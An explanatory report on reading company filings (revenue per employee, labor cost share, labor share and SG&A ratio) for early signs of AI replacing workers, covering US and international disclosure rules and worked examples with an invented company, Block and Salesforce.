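# Company financial statements as early warning signals of AI replacing labor

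## The question and the three ratios

Publicly traded companies must publish accounts. In the United States they file a yearly report, the 10-K, and a shorter quarterly one, the 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. Investors read these filings mainly to judge profit. Some analysts now also read them for signs that AI is doing work that companies used to pay people to do.

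They reason that managers who come to rely on AI decide, perhaps months before anyone loses a job, to leave vacancies open, drop a hiring plan or shrink a department's budget. Sales continue while payroll stops growing, so the ratio between the two changes. The people who would have filled those jobs affect national employment figures only later. If events usually happen in this order, company accounts could show AI replacing workers before employment statistics do.

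The data vendor Clarecast claims that its signals appear 12 to 18 months before AI-driven layoffs and that more than 1,300 US companies currently show all four, according to Search Engine Journal's *4 Warning Signs Your Marketing Team Is Next For AI Cuts*. The claim is mostly about future layoffs, and Clarecast draws on 300 million employment profiles as well as company records. Rattner (2026), an American investor, used only two figures from Microsoft's accounts. Revenue had risen 67% since 2022, to $332 billion, while the workforce had grown 1%. Rattner took this as a sign that big technology companies are the first to feel AI's effect on jobs.

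Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has used the same ratio, revenue per employee, to examine whether spending on AI pays off. He found that the ratio rose at seven technology giants and stayed flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as EconoTimes' *Slok Says AI Token Costs Are Pressuring Margins at Some U.S. Companies* reports. Analysts can therefore read a rise in revenue per employee as a sign of jobs lost to AI or of AI spending that pays off, though it may reflect both or neither.

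Interest in filings comes partly from frustration with official data. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation, notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the federal records linking workers to their employers over time arrive four to six months late. It also argues that the public has no access to detailed, impartial, real-time data on how AI affects workers and firms. The basic job count is faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys thousands of employers every month, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* puts the lag at less than a month. But the count gives jobs in total and by industry, so a few hundred unfilled posts at one company don't show up in it. Filings would have to supply that company-level detail, since they can hardly be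 published faster than a monthly survey.

In August 2026, analysts at Goldman Sachs already saw AI holding back hiring in official and unofficial data, though only in a narrow set of industries and workers. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that by December the analysts called the effect increasingly visible. Marketing and customer service are among the fields under pressure. A ratio that first moves in 2027 will be too late to give early warning in those fields.

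### What counts as labor substitution

Labor substitution means AI doing work that paid people did before, so that a company buys fewer labor hours for the same output. AI can also raise output with the same staff, which this definition does not count as substitution.

Suppose 100 people on a support desk answer 10,000 questions a week, and an AI tool lets each of them answer a quarter more. The company can keep answering 10,000 questions with 80 people, or keep all 100 and answer 12,500. Output per person is 125 questions a week either way, but only the 80-person desk is a case of labor substitution. The outcome depends a good deal on whether customers have another 2,500 questions worth answering. Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, makes the same distinction between automation and augmentation (AI helping people do their work) and warns that higher productivity does not automatically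 mean fewer jobs. The distinction also matters for new work over the longer run. Research on earlier technologies reviewed by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that newly created occupations added to employment particularly where the technology augmented work.

Many employers so far look more like the 100-person desk. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in its region about AI. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), published on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that layoffs have remained uncommon and that firms adjust mainly by retraining workers. Some firms have hired less because of AI, while others have added people to help them use it.

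Companies can replace labor with AI without laying anyone off. Human resource executives see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and in hiring that never happens, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that the effect may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. Goldman Sachs examined what companies tell investors and found a "nascent reluctance to hire in anticipation of potential productivity gains". Fortune (2026) reports that companies discussing AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings by 12% over the previous year, compared with 8% for all companies. That gap is suggestive, but across the economy Goldman found only a small and statistically insignificant link between AI adoption and labor market outcomes.

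A company that grows by 25% without hiring anyone is a borderline case, because it buys no fewer hours of labor than before. Whether AI replaced labor there depends on how many people the company would have hired without AI, which financial statements don't report. Rattner's Microsoft figures have this problem.

### Three ratios and an invented company

A hypothetical company has yearly revenue of $1,000m and 4,000 employees. Each employee costs it $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, or $400m in total. It buys $350m of goods and services from other companies. Part of that is purchased services, which is work bought from contractors, outsourcing firms and AI providers and does not count as employee pay. Its selling, general and administrative expense (SG&A), the accounting line for sales, marketing, head office and support functions, is $250m.

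**Revenue per employee** is a company's yearly revenue divided by its number of employees, here $250,000. Researchers like it because both figures are easy to find. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses it as a practical stand-in for productivity, since better measures need much richer data. However, the ratio doesn't directly measure labor substitution, which is defined in terms of hours and output rather than headcount and revenue. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered* that two businesses with equal headcounts can use quite different amounts of labor if one relies on part-time staff or longer schedules.

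**Labor cost share** is total employee pay and benefits divided by revenue. For the invented company, that is $400m divided by $1,000m, or 40%. Because the ratio is based on pay rather than headcount, a part-timer on half pay counts half as much as a full-timer.

The trouble with revenue as a yardstick is that much of it passes straight through to suppliers. A supermarket and a law firm with the same payroll have very different revenues, because the supermarket has to buy the food. Economists therefore prefer **value added**, which is revenue minus the goods and services a company buys from others. Here it is $1,000m less $350m, or $650m. Dividing pay and benefits by value added gives the **labor share**, 61.5% for this company. The remaining $250m of value added covers wear on equipment, interest, taxes and profit. (That it equals the SG&A figure is a coincidence.)

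The **SG&A ratio** is SG&A divided by revenue, here 25%. People looking for AI's effects are interested in it because SG&A covers much of a company's office work, including the marketing jobs in Clarecast's warning. But SG&A groups costs by purpose, whereas payroll and purchases group them by who receives the money. A marketing manager's salary counts as both payroll and SG&A, and an outside law firm's bill counts as both purchases and SG&A. So the $250m overlaps with the $400m and the $350m and should not be added to them. A fall in the SG&A ratio could mean fewer staff or a cheaper law firm.

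| Measure | Formula | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | revenue ÷ employees | $1,000m ÷ 4,000 = $250,000 |
| Labor cost share | pay and benefits ÷ revenue | $400m ÷ $1,000m = 40% |
| Value added | revenue − purchases from others | $1,000m − $350m = $650m |
| Labor share | pay and benefits ÷ value added | $400m ÷ $650m = 61.5% |
| SG&A ratio | SG&A ÷ revenue | $250m ÷ $1,000m = 25% |

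Which of these an outsider can work out for a real company depends on what disclosure rules make it publish.

### How the ratios hang together

Revenue per employee and the labor cost share are tied by arithmetic. Start from the labor cost share and divide top and bottom by the number of employees:

labor cost share = total labor cost ÷ revenue

= (total labor cost ÷ employees) ÷ (revenue ÷ employees)

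= average labor cost per employee ÷ revenue per employee

For the invented company, $100,000 ÷ $250,000 again gives 40%. The equation holds for every company in every year, whatever causes the ratios to change. For small changes, the percentage change in the labor cost share roughly equals the percentage change in average labor cost minus the percentage change in revenue per employee.

If revenue per employee rises by 10%, to $275,000, and average labor cost also rises by 10%, to $110,000, the labor cost share stays at 40%. If average labor cost rises by only 4% instead, to $104,000, the share drops to 37.8%. Rising revenue per employee and a falling labor cost share are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, because the first causes the second when labor cost per head doesn't change. The labor cost share adds information only about the average cost of an employee, which can change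 without anyone getting a raise, for instance when a company stops hiring juniors and its remaining staff are more senior on average.

The labor cost share equals the labor share multiplied by value added as a fraction of revenue. Here that is 61.5% × 65% = 40%. When a company buys more from suppliers, it has less value added per dollar of revenue, so its labor cost share can fall even if its labor share stays the same.

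Economists apply the same logic to whole countries. The national labor share is the fraction of economic output paid to workers. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) explains that this share falls when productivity, prices or both grow faster than wages. Productivity and prices together correspond to a company's revenue per employee, and wages correspond to its average labor cost.

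That national share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This is the lowest in a series that Nordqvist traces back to 1947. *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) puts the 1980s average at 62.4%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income (all income earned in the country). The two measures differ partly because statisticians have to make choices, such as how to divide a self-employed person's income between labor and capital. That problem doesn't arise for a listed company, because it has a payroll.

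The economists Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei tested two explanations for the fall in the labor share across industries in the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026). They found some role for technological change and less evidence that companies' market power had grown on its own. These findings don't settle whether AI has pushed the national labor share down, because technological change is a much broader category than AI and an industry average cannot show which companies changed how they work. Company accounts might fill that gap.

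### What a useful warning must do

To be worth acting on, a ratio has to move early, move for the right reason, and rarely move otherwise.

An early warning signal needs a useful lead time, meaning that it shows a change well before employment statistics do. Company accounts may not provide one. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026), Jonathan Rice of the Central Bank of Ireland and Giulia Maria Guerrini of the European Central Bank ask whether the gains that experiments find in single tasks, such as 15% in customer support, appear in company accounts at all. They suggest that accounts may lag partly because companies first have to pay for data, software, training and redesigned workflows. Payroll records are an alternative to company filings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks records from the payroll company ADP, on the theory that AI affects workers in some occupations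 and at some career stages first, which makes them a leading indicator for everyone else.

Testing an indicator against the outcome it should predict shows how much lead time, if any, it gives. In *Evaluating New LinkedIn Labor Market Tightness Indicators*, Li, Topa and Weber (2026) do this for another private data source, using public data to see how well LinkedIn's new measures of labor market tightness predict wage and price inflation. Company ratios should be tested the same way against employment.

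A ratio moves for the right reason when labor substitution causes the change. Timing alone can mislead. Job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but in research that Brookings reviews, the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and fits the rise in interest rates better. Companies' own explanations aren't reliable either. SIEPR notes that some layoffs that employers blame on AI seem to come from over-hiring during the pandemic or from a wish to free up cash for AI investment. Layoffs that fund AI investment are a result of AI, but AI isn't doing the work of the people laid off.

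A false alarm is a signal that fires when no labor substitution has happened, and even a modest false-alarm rate can make a signal much less reliable when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 companies out of 1,000 are replacing labor with AI. A ratio correctly flags 40 of them, but it also flags 10% of the other 950, which adds 95 false alarms. Only about 30% of the flagged companies are then replacing labor. If the false-alarm rate were 2%, that share would be 68%. The obvious way to lower the rate is to wait another year to see whether the ratio stays high, but that delays the warning by a year.

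## What companies disclose about workers and pay

Outsiders can calculate two of the three ratios for most listed US companies. Revenue and SG&A appear in every quarterly and annual report, so the SG&A ratio is available four times a year. Revenue per employee is normally available once a year, because the 10-K is the only periodic report that has to include headcount. Calculating the labor cost share requires total employee pay, which most US companies don't publish. A new accounting standard will require them to, starting with figures for 2027.

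### Revenue and expenses every quarter

According to the American law firm Ropes & Gray, current filing deadlines depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Companies with a float of $75 million or more generally have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file the 10-Q, and smaller ones have 45. The 10-K is due 60 days after the end of the year for the largest companies, 75 for the middle group and 90 for the smallest. No 10-Q covers the fourth quarter, so analysts calculate those figures by subtracting the first nine months from the full year.

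Most expense lines on a typical income statement group costs by purpose, such as cost of sales; selling, general and administrative expenses (SG&A); and research and development. Each line mixes salaries with other costs such as rent, software and depreciation, and most companies have not had to add up salaries across lines. Researchers who want a labor share for individual companies therefore have to estimate the missing pay figures. Banks are an exception because an SEC rule requires them to report salaries and employee benefits as a separate expense, so analysts can already calculate a bank's labor cost share.

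### The headcount figure

Headcount comes under a different set of rules, Regulation S-K, which covers the non-financial content of filings. Since November 2020, Item 101 has required companies to describe their "human capital resources", including the number of people they employ, to the extent that this is material to understanding the business. The SEC chose not to define human capital and let companies decide which other workforce measures to report. Smaller companies can follow a shorter version that asks for total employees and full-time employees.

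The result is a count of people on one date, usually at or near the end of the financial year. Suppose the invented company with revenue of $1,000m lays off 1,000 of its 4,000 employees on 1 December. Dividing revenue by the year-end headcount gives $333,000 per employee, while dividing by the year's average headcount of about 3,920 gives $255,000. The year-end figure is misleading because it leaves out 1,000 people who worked for 11 months of the year. A few companies, including Alphabet and Meta, have voluntarily reported their headcount every quarter in their earnings releases, which makes it possible to calculate a proper average.

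Headcount also leaves out contractors, agency staff and the employees of outsourcing firms. If AI takes over the work of 500 contractors, the company's headcount doesn't change, so the figure can miss real labor substitution as well as raise false alarms.

Item 101 doesn't require a breakdown by country or type of job. Microsoft volunteers both, but many companies give only a worldwide total. A company with a steady total may be cutting jobs in the United States and adding them elsewhere, and only the US cuts would affect US employment statistics. The rules are stricter for foreign companies that list shares in the US and file the annual Form 20-F. They must report employee numbers for three years, broken down by activity and location if possible, and the average number of temporary employees if there are many.

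Many employers don't file accounts with the SEC, including government bodies, nonprofit hospitals, most private companies, most universities, and the partnerships that run most large law firms. Private companies can come under SEC rules in a few ways, such as by selling bonds to the public. Otherwise, SEC filings don't cover their workers, however quickly the companies adopt AI.

### What international rules require

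Listed companies in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and many other places follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). These allow a company to group its expenses by purpose, as American companies do, but it must then also disclose its total expense for employee benefits, which include wages and salaries. An analyst can therefore calculate the labor cost share of SAP, the German software company, from its annual report, but can't do the same for Microsoft.

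A new standard, IFRS 18, applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027. Companies must still disclose their total employee costs, but must also show how much of that total falls under each expense line. British company law goes further, requiring large and medium-sized companies to report their average number of employees and their wage bill even if their shares aren't publicly traded.

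### The new US expense standard

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, issued Accounting Standards Update (ASU) 2024-03 on 4 November 2024. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* explains that investors had asked for a more detailed breakdown of lines such as cost of sales and SG&A. The update requires companies to give this detail in a footnote and leaves the income statement unchanged.

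A company starts with the expense lines on its income statement and picks out every line that contains at least one of five kinds of cost:

- purchases of inventory, such as raw materials and goods for resale
- employee compensation
- depreciation
- amortization of intangible assets, meaning the gradual write-off of things like patents
- depreciation and depletion in oil and gas production, and similar costs

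It then splits each of these lines in a table. A line that consists entirely of one kind of expense, such as depreciation, needs no split. Some items that companies already have to disclose elsewhere, such as certain write-downs, also get their own row. The rest goes into "other", with a description in words.

The invented company's footnote might look like this. The split is made up, but the totals match the revenue, pay, purchases and SG&A in the earlier example.

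| $ million | Cost of sales | SG&A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of inventory | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Employee compensation | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Depreciation | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Other | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total expense | 560 | 250 | 810 |

Outsiders now lack the pay total they need to calculate the labor cost share. The table also helps them calculate the labor share. Operating profit is $1,000m less $810m, or $190m, and adding back depreciation and pay gives value added of $650m. An analyst could also see how much of SG&A is pay, and so whether a fall in SG&A came from spending less on staff.

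Purchased services, however, have no separate row and would mostly be included in "other". Suppose pay within SG&A falls by $20m while "other" rises by $15m. The company is probably buying in work that its own staff used to do, but the numbers don't show whether software or another company's employees now do it. The company's description of "other" might explain this, if the company chooses to be specific.

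#### Who counts as an employee, and what counts as pay

Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, updated in September 2026, explains that an employee is someone whose work the company controls enough to be their employer under common law, or under local law abroad. Part-time, temporary and seasonal employees count. A worker leased from another firm counts only under strict conditions, including that the company using the worker has the exclusive right to set the worker's pay.

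Compensation covers nearly everything an employer gives in return for work, including wages, bonuses, shares, medical and pension benefits, and payroll taxes. This broadly matches the international definition, which should make American and European companies easier to compare. Companies must generally show one-time termination benefits separately, which matters in a year of layoffs because severance can raise employee costs even as headcount falls.

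A company reports employee compensation only for its own employees. In one of Deloitte's examples, a subsidiary has no legal employees because its parent's staff do the work and it reimburses their salaries. The subsidiary would report no employee compensation. The parent's group accounts would still include the salaries, so the omission would mainly mislead people who use a subsidiary's accounts. Deloitte notes that such arrangements are common among securities brokers, insurers and property companies.

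Manufacturers can report pay in two ways. If a factory pays $100m in wages to make goods and sells four-fifths of them within the year, it can report the full $100m, with an adjustment elsewhere in the table for the unsold stock, or only the $80m that relates to the goods it sold. Deloitte expects many companies to choose the first method because the second is hard to calculate. The full figure also better measures how much labor the factory bought, but dividing it by revenue makes the labor cost share look high in years when stocks build up and low in years when the factory sells them off.

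#### Selling expenses

ASU 2024-03 also requires companies to disclose total selling expenses, separating them from the rest of SG&A. FASB didn't define selling expenses, so each company chooses its own definition and discloses it once a year. One company's total may therefore include marketing staff that another's leaves out. The total also appears outside the main table and isn't split between pay and other costs. Analysts will see what a company spends on selling and what it pays SG&A staff, but not what it pays sales and marketing staff.

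Deloitte warns that companies may classify some costs differently even within the same industry. They can also use estimates and leave out immaterial amounts. The figures should therefore be better for tracking one company over time than for ranking companies.

### When the pay figures will appear

The standard applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports in years that begin after 15 December 2027. Companies that use the calendar year will report their first annual figure for 2027. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first figure will cover the year to June 2028. The dates below are based on the current deadlines for the largest companies.

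| | Calendar-year company | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| First annual pay figure | 2027, due 29 February 2028 | year to June 2028, due 29 August 2028 |
| First quarterly pay figure | January–March 2028, due 10 May 2028 | July–September 2028, due 9 November 2028 |
| First year-on-year change, if earlier years are not restated | early 2029 | summer 2029 |

Companies can apply the standard only from its start date, or also provide the same split for the earlier years in the report. They can adopt it early, so a few pay totals may appear in 10-Ks for 2026.

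The restatement option matters more for a warning signal than the start date. A single year's labor cost share is weak evidence about AI, so analysts need the change from one year to the next. At a calendar-year company that doesn't restate earlier years, the first available change will be from 2027 to 2028, in a report due in early 2029. The 2027 figure will already reflect any labor substitution before that year.

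### Proposals that would reduce disclosure

In 2026 the SEC proposed three sets of changes that relate to these figures. None was final as of the latest accounts, from mid to late November 2026, and none appears to remove the annual headcount.

#### Half-yearly reports

On 5 May the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs with a single half-yearly report, Form 10-S. Ropes & Gray explains that companies of any size could choose this, one year at a time, by ticking a box on the 10-K. Form 10-S would have the same contents as a 10-Q but cover six months, and companies would still have 40 or 45 days to file.

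At a large calendar-year company that switched to half-yearly reporting, job cuts in January would first affect the filed accounts in August instead of May. Results for July to September, now due in November, would come out only as part of the annual figures in February. The new pay table would presumably follow the same timetable. The proposal makes no general change to the rules on earnings releases, so companies could still announce quarterly results. But those releases need not include the footnotes, where the pay split will appear.

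The comment period on the SEC's semiannual reporting proposal closed on 6 July. On 31 July, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* page still listed the rule as proposed and said that many comments had yet to be posted. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), published on 24 November, also treats the rule as a proposal and argues that the SEC overstates its benefits and understates its harms. The rule would not affect headcount, which companies already report annually.

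#### Lighter rules for most companies

Two weeks later, on 19 May, the SEC proposed sorting most companies into two groups. Only companies with a public float of at least $2 billion and five years of reporting would face the full requirements. The rest, about 81% of public companies by the SEC's estimate, could use lighter rules. According to Orrick's *Proposed Filer Status Reforms* (2026), 44% of companies can already use the lighter rules on pay disclosure.

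The group with lighter disclosure rules accounts for only about 6.5% of the total public float, so investors would lose detail on a small part of the market. The loss could be larger for anyone tracking jobs, because a chain of shops or call centers can have a low market value and a big payroll. A newly listed company would also stay in this group for at least five years, whatever its size.

The lighter rules include a shorter description of the business, which is where headcount appears. If the SEC extends the version that smaller companies use today, companies would still have to disclose headcount, and more of them would have to state how many employees are full-time. Newly listed companies could also delay adopting new accounting standards until private companies have to adopt them. That probably wouldn't delay ASU 2024-03, because the existing option covers only standards that also apply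 to private companies, and ASU 2024-03 generally doesn't apply to them.

The largest companies would keep their current requirements for now. But the SEC's chairman called the plan one of the first steps in a wider overhaul, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026), so their requirements may change later.

#### The pay ratio

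Most large US companies now publish the pay of their median employee, the one in the middle when everyone except the chief executive is ranked by pay. They have reported it since 2018, under a rule that requires them to compare it with the chief executive's pay. The figure appears in the proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the annual meeting. The ranking includes part-time, seasonal and foreign employees, although companies can leave out a small share of the foreign ones. It doesn't include people who work for unaffiliated contractors.

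Median pay is a poor substitute for total pay. If the invented company's median employee earns $80,000 but a few high salaries pull the average up to $100,000, multiplying the median by 4,000 employees gives $320m instead of $400m. The labor cost share would then be 32% instead of 40%. Companies can also use the same median employee for three years if the workforce hasn't changed much.

On 13 November the SEC (2026) proposed to narrow the group of employees that companies use to calculate median pay. Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Just Put Executive Pay Disclosure on a Diet* that only full-time US employees would count, and that companies would identify the median employee every five years instead of every three. The lighter rules proposed in May would excuse about 81% of companies from publishing the ratio of CEO pay to median pay.

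Excluding foreign staff from median pay would make the figure less useful for telling AI replacement from offshoring. Suppose a company has nine full-time US employees besides the chief executive. Four support workers earn $50,000 each, and the others earn $80,000, $120,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000, so the median is $80,000. If AI replaces the four support workers, the median of the remaining five is $150,000. If the company instead moves the four jobs to its own staff abroad at $10,000 each, the median stays at $80,000 under the current rule. Under the proposed rule, it would be $150,000 in both cases.

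The SEC's proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would not amend Item 101, which covers headcount. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and companies must follow the existing rules in the meantime. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), if the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, calendar-year companies could use them in their 2028 proxy statements and would have to from 2029.

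## How replacing workers with AI moves through the accounts

Suppose the invented company, with revenue of $1,000m and 4,000 employees, lays off 200 support staff and buys an AI service to answer customers' questions instead. The 200 people cost $20m a year in pay and benefits. The AI service costs $6m a year, and the company pays $8m in one-time severance. It keeps the same customers and prices, so revenue doesn't change. The company counts customer support in SG&A.

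### One replacement, line by line

Once severance costs have ended, payroll is $380m instead of $400m. Purchases from other companies rise from $350m to $356m, which reduces value added to $644m. SG&A falls to $236m because it includes $20m less pay and $6m more in purchases. Operating profit rises by $14m a year.

The first year looks different, and the size of the difference depends on when the layoffs happen. In the table, pay includes severance, and headcount is the year-end figure.

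| | Before | First year, layoffs on 1 January | First year, layoffs on 1 July | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $400m | $388m | $398m | $380m |
| SG&A | $250m | $244m | $251m | $236m |
| Operating profit | $190m | $196m | $189m | $204m |
| Revenue per employee | $250,000 | $263,000 | $263,000 | $263,000 |
| Labor cost share | 40.0% | 38.8% | 39.8% | 38.0% |
| Labor share | 61.5% | 60.2% | 61.5% | 59.0% |
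| SG&A ratio | 25.0% | 24.4% | 25.1% | 23.6% |

If the layoffs happen in January, severance offsets $8m of the $14m saving. If they happen in July, the company saves only $7m that year, less than the $8m severance, so the SG&A ratio rises in the year that AI takes over the work. The labor share barely changes. Only revenue per employee reaches its final value immediately, because the year-end headcount already excludes the 200 people.

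The quarterly figures for the July layoffs are even more misleading. SG&A normally runs at $62.5m a quarter, or 25% of revenue. It rises to $67m, or 26.8%, in the July to September results, published in early November. It then falls to $59m, or 23.6%, in October to December, but that figure comes out only with the annual report in February. Someone watching the SG&A ratio would first see it rise, and would see it fall only about eight months after the layoffs.

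Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026, and its managers credited AI. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains its first-quarter letter to shareholders, includes severance and related costs in the ordinary expense lines. General and administrative expense rose 74% from a year earlier, sales and marketing 29%, and product development 37%. The first two, which together make up SG&A, rose from 17.3% of revenue to 24.9%. Part of that increase was money set aside for legal cases, which Block also includes in general and administrative expense. Without severance, legal and similar charges, general and administrative expense fell 4% and product development fell 9%.

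Block's charges continued in the second quarter, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reports $365m of contingencies, restructuring and other charges. Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports operating income of $447m, down from $484m a year earlier. Adjusted operating income, which excludes such charges, rose from $550m to $864m. Third-quarter charges were $435m, mostly for legal cases, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). By then the layoffs did show in an unadjusted line, product development expense. It fell 11% from a year earlier to $636m, while gross profit grew 22%, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026).

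Adjusted figures avoid the severance problem, but each company decides what to exclude from them. Even a clear fall in Block's costs wouldn't prove that AI caused it. Estrada (2026) notes in *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'* that many observers asked whether Block was just correcting its pandemic-era hiring. Gross profit per employee had already risen from roughly $750,000 in 2024 to $1m in 2025, before the layoffs, and Fortune (2026) calculates that Block's targets imply about $2m for 2026. Checking that figure requires the headcount in Block's next 10-K, due about a year after the layoffs.

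Some companies report severance separately from their other expenses. Salesforce (2026), which sells business software, lists restructuring on its own line of the income statement. The charge was $80m in the quarter to April 2026, up from $36m a year earlier. Salesforce's SG&A therefore excludes this charge, while an analyst has to find Block's severance within its other expenses. As a result, the two companies' SG&A ratios are not directly comparable in a year of layoffs.

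### Where AI spending goes

The same AI subscription can appear in different expense lines, depending on its purpose. If it runs inside a product that the company sells, it is usually a cost of sales. If engineers use it to write code, it belongs in research and development. Tools for marketing, recruitment or head office go into SG&A. Block reported in its first-quarter letter that higher software and cloud costs partly offset lower staff costs in product development, but it didn't say how much of the increase was for AI.

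A company may record the pay it saves and the AI bill that replaces it on different lines. Suppose the invented company's technology department buys the AI service under a cloud contract that the company charges to cost of sales. SG&A then falls by the full $20m, to 23.0% of revenue, which overstates the saving. If the support staff's pay had been in cost of sales to begin with, replacing them wouldn't lower the SG&A ratio.

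Salesforce is an example of the second kind. It cut its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 as AI agents took over cases, according to Benzinga's *Salesforce Reportedly Trims Workforce, Appoints New Leaders Amid AI Pivot*. But the company reports the cost of customer support within its cost of revenues, in a line called "subscription and support". In the quarter to April 2026 that line was 21% higher than a year earlier, while subscription and support revenue grew 14%. The line also includes the cost of running the software for customers, which probably hides any saving on staff from outsiders.

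#### Renting and owning

Instead of subscribing to an AI service, the invented company could pay $18m for servers that last three years and run the AI itself (ignoring electricity and repairs). The $18m is capital spending, so the company charges $6m a year as depreciation rather than deducting the full amount from profit when it pays. If it puts the depreciation in SG&A, the SG&A ratio is 23.6%, the same as with the subscription. The labor cost share is 38% either way.

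The labor share differs between the two cases because a subscription reduces value added and equipment doesn't. The company uses up the subscription within the year but keeps the servers, and value added is measured before subtracting their depreciation. Value added is therefore $644m with the subscription and $650m with the servers, which makes the labor share 59.0% and 58.5%, respectively. Two companies that replace the same people at the same yearly cost can report different labor shares because one rents its AI and the other owns the equipment. The gap is small here, but it grows with AI spending.

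Software is harder to classify than servers. Under US rules, a customer has bought software if its contract lets it take a copy without a significant penalty and it could realistically run that copy on its own machines or with another provider. Deloitte's *FASB Amends Guidance on Cloud Computing Arrangements* explains that the company records this software as an intangible asset and writes it off over time, and that an arrangement that doesn't meet both conditions is a service contract. Most subscriptions to AI models are therefore service contracts.

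Setting up a service contract can be expensive too, and FASB (2018) changed the accounting rules for those costs. Companies used to charge many set-up costs to profit immediately, but they now have to spread qualifying costs over the term of the contract. KPMG warns that this changes their financial ratios. If the invented company spends $3m on setting up a three-year AI contract, it pays out $9m in the first year but reports an expense of $7m, because only $1m of the set-up cost is charged each year. BDO's *Why Capitalizing Cloud Computing Costs Matters for Tech Companies* adds that this $1m must go in the same expense line as the subscription fee, not with depreciation. An outsider therefore can't separate the set-up costs from the price of the service.

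### When the AI bill grows

A salary is roughly fixed, but an AI bill can change with the amount of text the AI reads and writes. Providers often charge by the token, a chunk of text such as a word or part of one. If the invented company's usage triples at the same price, its yearly bill rises from $6m to $18m and its saving shrinks from $14m to $2m. If the bill reaches $25m, the company spends $5m more a year than it did with 200 extra employees.

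| Yearly AI bill | Revenue per employee | Labor cost share | Labor share | SG&A ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | $263,000 | 38.0% | 59.0% | 23.6% |
| $18m | $263,000 | 38.0% | 60.1% | 24.8% |
| $25m | $263,000 | 38.0% | 60.8% | 25.5% |

The AI bill doesn't affect revenue per employee or the labor cost share, because neither includes it. That is an advantage for counting lost jobs, since the 200 people are gone whether or not the company saved money. The SG&A ratio measures the saving instead. With a $25m bill, it is higher than before the layoffs, so anyone relying on it would miss a case of AI replacing workers.

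Some companies are already getting large bills for AI. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". His team does AI research, which needs far more computing power than a support desk, so an ordinary company's costs may look very different. Uber's engineers had reportedly used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. In the same month, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) described Anthropic's move to charging by the token and predicted higher prices from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

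By contrast, later data from Ramp, a company that helps businesses track their spending, showed token use rising in August and September 2026 while spending stayed flat, so these customers paid less per token. The data cover only some of Ramp's customers. EconoTimes also reports that Slok observed some businesses outside technology cutting their AI budgets. A company that cuts its AI budget because the service costs more than the workers it replaced may start hiring again, which would return the ratios to their original levels.

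### Slower routes than layoffs

Companies can also save labor by leaving vacancies open, hiring less as they grow or moving people to other work. They can use the savings to cut prices or win customers. Each choice affects the ratios differently. The table shows each choice separately for the invented company, with the $6m AI service in every case.

| Route | Revenue per employee | Labor cost share | Labor share | SG&A ratio |
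|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $250,000 | 40.0% | 61.5% | 25.0% |
| Layoffs, after severance | $263,000 | 38.0% | 59.0% | 23.6% |
| Unfilled vacancies, first year | $256,000 | 39.5% | 61.3% | 25.1% |
| Fewer hires while revenue grows 10% | $262,000 | 38.2% | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| Staff moved to sales | $250,000 | 40.0% | 62.1% | 25.6% |
| Staff moved to research and development | $250,000 | 40.0% | 62.1% | 23.6% |
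| Layoffs, saving passed on in lower prices | $259,000 | 38.5% | 60.3% | 23.9% |
| Layoffs, saving spent on advertising | $263,000 | 38.0% | 60.3% | 25.0% |

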